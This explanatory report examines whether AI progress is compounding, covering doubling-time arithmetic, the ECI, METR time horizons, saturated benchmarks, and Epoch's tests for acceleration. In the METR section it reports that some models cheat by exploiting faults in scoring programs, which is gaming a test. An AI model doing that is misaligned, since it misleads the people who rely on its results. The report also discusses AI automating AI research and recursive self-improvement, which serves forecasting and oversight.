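# Judging claims that AI progress is compounding: capability gains, product launches and shifting expectations

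## What it means to say that AI progress is compounding

Many people who build, study and write about artificial intelligence (AI) now describe its progress, meaning the improvement in what AI systems can do, as compounding. The word comes from finance, where interest compounds when it is added to a deposit and earns interest itself, so that the same percentage brings in more money each year. Similarly, AI progress compounds if each gain adds to the base that the next one builds on or helps to produce the next one. The systems in question are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the newest can write software, run experiments and work for hours on a task with little supervision. If their progress does compound, forecasts that extend last year's gains in a straight line will be too low, and governments, firms and safety researchers will have less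 time to prepare than those forecasts suggest.

People who say AI progress is compounding mean different things by it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote that the rate at which models improve "is accelerating". They reported that the length of task models could reliably complete on their own had been doubling about every four months, where it had earlier doubled every seven. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In the same month, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, described "a compounding revolution which could take a century" in *When will average people feel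 AI's impact?* (2026). He meant that infrastructure and a general process of improvement build up over decades while AI spreads slowly into daily life, which could be true even if Amodei is wrong about the summer.

### Steady growth, acceleration and feedback

The most modest reading is steady growth, in which progress adds the same percentage in every period, like a savings account at a fixed rate. The steps get bigger only because the base does. Amodei had used the language of steady growth earlier in 2026, in the title of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

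Acceleration is a stronger claim than compounding because it means the percentage growth rate itself goes up. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made this claim at an Amazon Web Services conference on 1 December 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027.

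On the feedback reading, the percentage goes up because AI is helping to build AI. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, which Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* (August 2026) describes as a closed loop in which each version of a model produces the next without needing a human engineer. Nobody claims to have reached it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed speed limits to prevent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he wrote that models cannot yet build their successors without people but could become able to in the near future. The feedback that he and others say is already under way is partial, because people still choose the problems and judge the results.

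### The arithmetic of growth

Steady growth has a simple equation, from which Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, builds up the more explosive cases. Let A be some measure of capability, A₀ its value at the start, t the time and k the growth rate. If A changes in proportion to its own size, then

dA/dt = kA, and so A(t) = A₀e^(kt).

Setting A(t) equal to 2A₀ gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. T doesn't depend on A, so a doubling takes as long at a high level as at a low one. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, exponential growth is a straight line.

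To let the growth rate vary with the level, economists raise A to a power p:

dA/dt = kA^p.

With p equal to 1, this is the exponential again. With p between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before it, by a constant factor of 2^(1−p). Doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite; the model must stop describing the world by that date. There is a good precedent for caution. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data and got a singularity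 on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without one.

One of Ord's main results is that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, where the growing quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions has no limit, so the curve keeps getting steeper but A stays finite at every point in time. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of acceleration but not, on its own, of an approaching singularity.

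The phrase "doubling time" becomes ambiguous once growth speeds up. It can mean ln 2 divided by the current growth rate, or the time that actually passes before the quantity doubles. Li and colleagues work through a case with p = 1.39, a value they use only for illustration. If the doubling time is 4.5 months in the first sense, the first doubling actually takes 3.94 months and the singularity comes after 16.65 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months.

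Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length could grow in three ways. It could double every seven months or every four months, the older and newer rates that Favaro and Clark give. Or the first doubling could take seven months and each later one a tenth less time than the one before, so that doublings finish at months 7, 13.3, 19 and 24.1.

| Pattern of doubling | After one year | After two years | After four years |
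|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 116 hours |
| Every 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 4,096 hours |
| 7 months, then a tenth less each time | 3.5 hours | 15.8 hours | about 2,030 hours |

Only the last row accelerates, and after two years it is still far behind the steady four-month row, which it catches at about month 52. Its doubling times add up to 70 months, so the pattern has to break before month 70. Growth can be fast without accelerating, and over a planning horizon of a year or two, speed can matter more than acceleration. After the first year, the accelerating row is ahead of the steady seven-month row by only about eleven minutes of task length, a gap too small for any test of AI models to detect.

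The doubling time reportedly fell from seven months to four. It may have dropped once and settled, which would put AI on the second row, or it may still be falling. Favaro and Clark forecast that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. That forecast requires only that the four-month trend continue.

### What is it that improves?

The software and products built around a model can improve while the model stays the same, although the example treated the model as the thing that gets better. A model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers developers set by training. A product is what customers use, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or a search page, and it combines one or more models with an interface, a price and usage limits. The harness is the software between the two that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it through a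 task. Favaro and Clark report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for someone to copy and paste. A change like that takes both a more capable model and a harness that lets it act, and a count of lines doesn't measure how much each contributed.

Training compute is the computation used to produce a model, and inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer a request or carry out a task. A developer can get a better result by using more of either, so a record score may reflect a better method or just more computation.

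A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, models must fix a real bug in an open-source codebase, working from the bug report, and the fix must pass the project's tests. In two years, models went from low single digits on it to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell models apart. Saturation often arrives below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution. Measuring task length avoids the ceiling of a percentage score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the model's success rate drops to 50%. This measure also stops working when the test contains too few long tasks.

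The frontier is the best result that any model has reached by a given date. Estimates of how fast it is advancing depend considerably on whether they include models that companies have built but not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter essay of November 2026, shows this with Anthropic's models. With only the public models, the estimated speed-up is about 1.7 times, and a sceptic could explain the results as a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate to about 1.9 times, and the results no longer fit that explanation.

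### What would count for and against each reading

If growth is steady, a quantity measured the same way throughout should multiply by the same factor in each equal period. Doubling times that lengthen or shorten are evidence against steady growth. The most likely departure from this pattern is a slowdown, since many processes that look exponential at first turn out to follow an S-curve. Ord gives the standard equation for such a curve, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the growing quantity and K is its ceiling. The second term is negligible while A is small and stops growth when A reaches K. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that their exponential trends may be S-curves, but say they have not yet seen a bend.

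A straight line on a logarithmic chart is also weaker evidence of compounding than it looks. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that before AI helped much with research, companies kept progress steady by expanding their staff and compute exponentially, which offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Capability rose exponentially during that period because its inputs did. Earlier gains may have helped attract the money for that expansion, but the chart alone cannot show that they did.

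If progress is accelerating, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. A constant doubling time would refute acceleration, and so would a bend caused only by a change in the mix of things being added up. For example, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualised, in the part of 2026 then complete. OpenAI had been growing three- or four-fold a year and Anthropic ten-fold. Total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, and it would have done so even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

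The choice of examples can also wrongly suggest that progress is slowing. Favaro and Clark illustrate their claim with Claude models that managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. Task length rose about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, which taken alone would suggest a slowdown, but three models from one company are too few to show whether progress is compounding or slowing.

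To show feedback, the evidence has to connect faster progress to AI's own work. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". Capabilities must advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to extra compute or other inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both conditions, and Cotra reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has already met them.

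Progress can accelerate without feedback if a company buys computers faster than before. Even when there is feedback, progress may not accelerate. AI may save researchers a great deal of labour, but if the remaining problems get harder at the same pace, the help only keeps progress from slowing down. Other parts of the work may also become bottlenecks, as Favaro and Clark report happened with human code review once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. So neither a survey in which engineers feel much faster nor a count of code establishes that models are improving faster.

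Favaro and Clark nonetheless argue that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each researcher now directs far more work. That doesn't seem to follow. If every researcher comes to direct four times as much work and that multiple then stays the same, progress gets only one boost. For the boost to compound, better models have to keep raising the multiple, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Cotra is explicit that this is a further assumption, and her subtitle about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving within a year begins with "if".

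### A short history of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the feedback argument in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 1999 expressed the feedback loop as differential equations, in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer chips. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil extended the idea to technology in general with his "law of accelerating returns". He argued that each generation of tools helps to make the next, and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Ord and other recent modellers work in the same tradition, using equations largely borrowed from growth economics.

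### The order of checks

Judging a claim that AI progress is compounding starts with whether its author means steady growth, acceleration or feedback. The next question is how progress was measured, because a doubling time is meaningless without the scale, the models counted and the harness they ran in. That measure can then show whether the trend has accelerated. If it has, it remains to estimate how much of the acceleration AI itself caused, and then whether the feedback loop can continue as ideas get harder to find. People can also misjudge progress by mistaking a better product for a better model or a burst of launches for a jump in ability, and they get used to new abilities so fast that real gains can seem ordinary. These errors are worth checking for even when the measured trend looks clear, since most people encounter AI through products and news and will judge its pace by them.

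## Choosing what to measure

A single benchmark can measure AI progress for only a short time before models outgrow it. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its collection of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the tier's 50 problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Models much weaker than the best of July 2025 would all score close to zero, and models stronger than Astra will all score close to 100%. Tier 4 can therefore rank models only across about fourteen months of progress.

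Even within those months, the percentage is a poor guide to pace. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve as models improve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. If ability had risen at a steady rate from the first Tier 4 score to the last, a standard S-curve through those two points would give scores of roughly 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98% at equal intervals. The gains would be 17, 38, 29 and 9 points, so progress would appear to speed up and then slow down even though its rate was constant. This is only an illustration, because Epoch changed the problems along the way.

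### How the ECI joins many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the short life of single tests by putting the results of many on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It is close to item response theory, which, according to *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), examiners have mainly used to estimate people's ability from their answers to test questions. With AI, the model takes the place of the examinee. The formula is

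P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the task. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, a(θ − b) is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Near that point the chance rises by a/4 for each unit of ability, so on a test with a = 4, an extra tenth of a unit raises it by about ten percentage points. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to whole benchmarks, so in their work P is the score a model should get.

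In their results, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65, the last two at their high reasoning settings. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, is the zero point of the scale, with b = 0 and a = 1, so GPT-4's predicted score on it is σ(1.60), or 83%. On an imaginary harder test with b = 2.5 and a = 4, its predicted score is σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−3.6), or about 3%.

| Model | Ability (θ) | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder test |
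|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

o1 and GPT-5 score almost the same on WinoGrande but 36 points apart on the harder test. Epoch infers models' abilities from their scores. If a new model scored 50% on the harder test, Epoch would estimate its ability at 2.5, even if nobody had run it on WinoGrande. Two models that share no test can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their tests.

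Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, since adding 5 to every ability and difficulty, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged. To settle on one set, they fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published ECI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version called the AECI.

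One strength of the formula is that it contains neither dates nor training compute, so any trend over time has to come from the scores themselves. Its main weakness is that it reduces each model to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A company that concentrates on skills with many benchmarks can therefore raise its index faster than its models improve in general. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every score on those is still near zero. The first model to do well on one could be rated too highly until other models' results correct the estimate.

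Scores that Epoch collects from outside sources also come from different harnesses, so a better harness can raise the index even when the model is no better. Guessing is a smaller problem, though a model that picks at random still gets about 25% on a test with four options per question. For one of its other indexes, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate from the raw score, then divides by the difference between the highest possible score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a highest possible score of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

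### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, skilled-human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets the figure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives the model a harness, runs it six times on every task and looks for runs in which it cheated. Finally it fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. The curve is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

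P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

A model's time horizons at different success rates are usually far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the horizons METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would reach 95% success only on tasks of under four minutes and 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

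Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a 50% success threshold doesn't address it. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a twelve-hour horizon can be left unsupervised to do twelve hours' worth of work. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways. Nobody has the data to say whether the same is true at 99%.

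The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The comparison is with someone who has no background in the project, such as a new freelance contractor. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

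A time horizon also depends on the tasks and test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning first, and put its 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra had nearly saturated that test too. On METR's latest suite, with tools and written reasoning, Astra reportedly manages tasks that take about a working week.

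### Why "accelerating" needs a scale

The ECI and the time horizon rank models in largely the same order, but one can show acceleration when the other does not. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale, θ, tracks the logarithm of METR's horizon, with the horizon in minutes close to e^(3.69θ − 4.58). The formula gives just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's own estimates. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 0.19 units of ability, or roughly five ECI points. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same rule of thumb for the 80% horizon.

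If the best models gain a steady 15 ECI points a year, task length doubles every four months. At that pace, one hour becomes 8 hours after a year and 64 after two, as in the earlier table. Progress is steady on the ECI and on the logarithm of hours, but it accelerates when measured in hours, with a gain of 7 in the first year and 56 in the second.

More test data can't reveal which of these scales is the true one. Replace θ and b with φ = e^θ and d = e^b, and the item-response formula becomes

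P = φ^a / (φ^a + d^a).

A model that measures capability as φ, an exponential function of θ, predicts exactly the same test scores as one that uses θ. Yet if θ rises in a straight line, φ grows exponentially. The order of the models and the dates on which they passed each level don't depend on the scale, but the distance between two levels does. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before testing for acceleration, so steady exponential growth in task length did not count as acceleration.

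The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

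Measuring by task length could make recent progress look less impressive than it was. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon rose tenfold in the first 21 months and eighteenfold in the next 14. If Fithian is right, most of the first rise was across easy tasks, so the speed-up after 2024 would be larger on a scale of difficulty than it appears on METR's chart.

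The right scale depends on the question. A manager who wants to know when AI could take over week-long projects needs a scale measured in hours. For checking whether a trend has broken, a scale on which past progress was close to a straight line is better, because a bend then at least marks a departure from the past. In either case, analysts should choose the scale before they see the newest results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one on which the curve bends the way they want.

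### How measures fail

Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has too few failures to reliably estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

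The first symptom was wider confidence intervals. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum discussion, quotes METR's 95% confidence interval for that model as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A participant noted that Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours but about half of those of four to sixteen, whereas the fitted curve assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. That range spans almost four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A single record-breaking model is therefore weak evidence of whether the trend has changed.

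METR has since built a harder suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that on the longer tasks, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the time horizon is still doubling every few months.

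Models did badly on the judgment tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't find a single one useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new suite therefore has some room again to measure stronger models, but it also gives more reason to doubt that a single time horizon describes all kinds of research work.

The human times are another source of error, especially for long tasks, where METR can only estimate them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in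 every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph because the sample of human testers is small and biased and the tasks are contrived. This is a strong objection to the exact number of hours but a weaker one to the trend, which ErnestScribbler's changes affected little. But changing the tasks can matter more than changing the human times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, notes that the estimated pace became a lot faster after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

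Some models also cheat by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and the choice can greatly change the horizon of a model that cheats often. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and said the figures were not robust. A result that depends this much on the scoring rule isn't usable as a point on a trend line.

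Even careful benchmarks contain faulty problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that people checked before its release. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that fixed every bug properly could still lose up to 16 points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Scores that level off near the top could therefore mean either that models have stopped improving or that they have already solved the fair problems. Epoch AI found errors in its own benchmark too, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

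Benchmark tasks also differ widely from ordinary work. METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks that a program can score, whereas real projects have unclear goals, involve other people and build on earlier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. By that estimate, the agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, compared with about a week on METR's new suite. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

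Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how METR defines the horizon, which is based on a newcomer's time. Naam says a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times too long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

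### Prices and revenue

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do and largely ignore cost. Another approach is to fix a level of ability and track its price. If a task cost $10 last year and costs $1 now at the same success rate, something has improved. This measure also avoids some of the problems with saturated tests, because it can still show progress when the best model no longer fails.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter review from November 2026, Zvi discusses the charts that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol. He finds that on most of them, Anthropic's best models reach similar top scores, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. He adds that companies select such charts to flatter their own products. The charts also compare rival models at a single moment, so they don't show how fast the price of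 a fixed ability falls.

A price can fall for reasons unrelated to better AI, such as cheaper chips, a new competitor that forces margins down, or a company selling at a loss to win customers. It can also rise because demand has outrun the supply of computers. Companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, but the price per token is especially misleading because a model with a higher one can be cheaper per task if it needs fewer tokens. Price is usable as evidence only if the comparison keeps the tasks and success rate fixed, includes everything spent on each task, and uses the cheapest model available at each date. Even then, it measures how cheaply companies can supply an existing ability, not how fast new abilities arrive.

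METR has tried to combine cost and performance in one number, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The estimated horizons ran from $0 to $3,300, with real gains of about 1% from GPT-5.5 and 1.5% from Opus 4.8. The cost of the human work is very uncertain and the trial covers a single task, but the measure has no maximum score and includes the cost of experiments as well as labour.

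Company revenue is a less direct measure of ability. It depends on how many customers a company has, how much they use its models and what it charges them, and all three can change while the models stay the same. A sales team can win contracts for last year's model, and a price cut can reduce revenue just as models improve. Revenue also lags behind ability, because firms take time to sign contracts and change how they work. A shift in market share can change how fast the industry's total revenue grows, as it did when Anthropic's share grew. Companies often quote annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year and so exaggerates a good period. Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation should make its figures more reliable, since listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

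Revenue shows that customers find the products worth paying for, which no benchmark can establish. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of AI, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month. That is strong evidence of demand within the company, but it doesn't show how much the models improved, if at all.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
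| Single benchmark | Progress on one skill while scores are in the middle range | Saturates quickly, and faulty or leaked problems distort scores |
| ECI | Long trends across many tests | Reduces ability to one number and favours skills that are easy to test |
| 50% time horizon | Growth in the length of tasks a model can do, in units people understand | Needs long tasks and reliable human times, and describes mostly tidy technical work |
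| 80% time horizon | How much shorter tasks must be for more dependable results | Still allows one failure in five |
| Success on real work | Whether gains on benchmarks carry over into practice | Tasks change from month to month, and companies mostly grade their own |
| Expenditure horizon | The budget up to which AI is better value than a person | METR has tried it on only one task, with an uncertain human cost |
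| Price of a fixed ability | How much cheaper an existing ability has become | Moves with margins, chip costs and competition |
| Company revenue | Whether customers will pay, and how much | Moves with sales, prices and market share, often long after the models change |

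## Testing whether progress has sped up

Almost any chart of AI scores seems to bend somewhere, because the scores are noisy and new models arrive at irregular intervals. To test whether a bend is real, an analyst first settles on a scale and a list of models, then fits several curves, including a straight line, to the earlier scores and checks which best predicts the later ones. If a bending curve predicts best, it should do so again from a different start date. The analyst should also check that the bend doesn't just reflect companies releasing models more often.

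Epoch AI has run the most thorough public tests of whether AI progress has sped up. It mainly measures progress in ECI points and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Its basic list of models includes only those that beat every earlier model at release.

### One bend or none

In the first of these studies, Epoch AI fitted only two curves to 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. One was a straight line, and the other was two lines that meet at a break. Of the 5,000 break dates tried, 8 April 2024 left the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

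A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, because it has more numbers to adjust. Statisticians correct for this with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which measure the errors and add a penalty for each adjustable number, so a lower score is better. The broken line had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight one, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. The gap in AIC gives an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of a break, and the gap in BIC gives 5.7 to 1.

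That is fairly good evidence that the trend changed, but the size and date of the change remain very uncertain. Epoch resampled the data many times and got 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. The study also didn't test a curve that steepens gradually, so a smooth acceleration would have looked like a break too. Ho and colleagues, whose paper on the index also uses a single breakpoint, concede that real accelerations might be more continuous.

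### Eight curves and unseen scores

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test on four measures. The first two were the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems to FrontierMath, into one index with the same item-response formula as the ECI. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

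| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope once |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Keeps rising, but more and more gently |
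| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Reasoning models are those that work through a problem at length before answering. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

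Of the eight curves, only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can represent a slowdown, so the list is much better suited to finding an acceleration. None is an S-curve. METR also leaves S-curves out of its own analysis because its data show no slowdown yet, and without one, a tiny change in the scores can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. On the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models available up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed the later ones. It then repeated this through the rest of the data, adding one observation each time. This guards against a curve that fits the noise in old scores but predicts new ones badly. Epoch measured error as the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared miss. A curve that missed three later models by 1, 2 and 4 points would have an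 error of √((1 + 4 + 16)/3), or about 2.6 points.

Epoch calculated this error for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use six months as the main test, to balance forecasting usefully far ahead against having enough data to check the forecast. It also dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would perform best. Epoch counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers.

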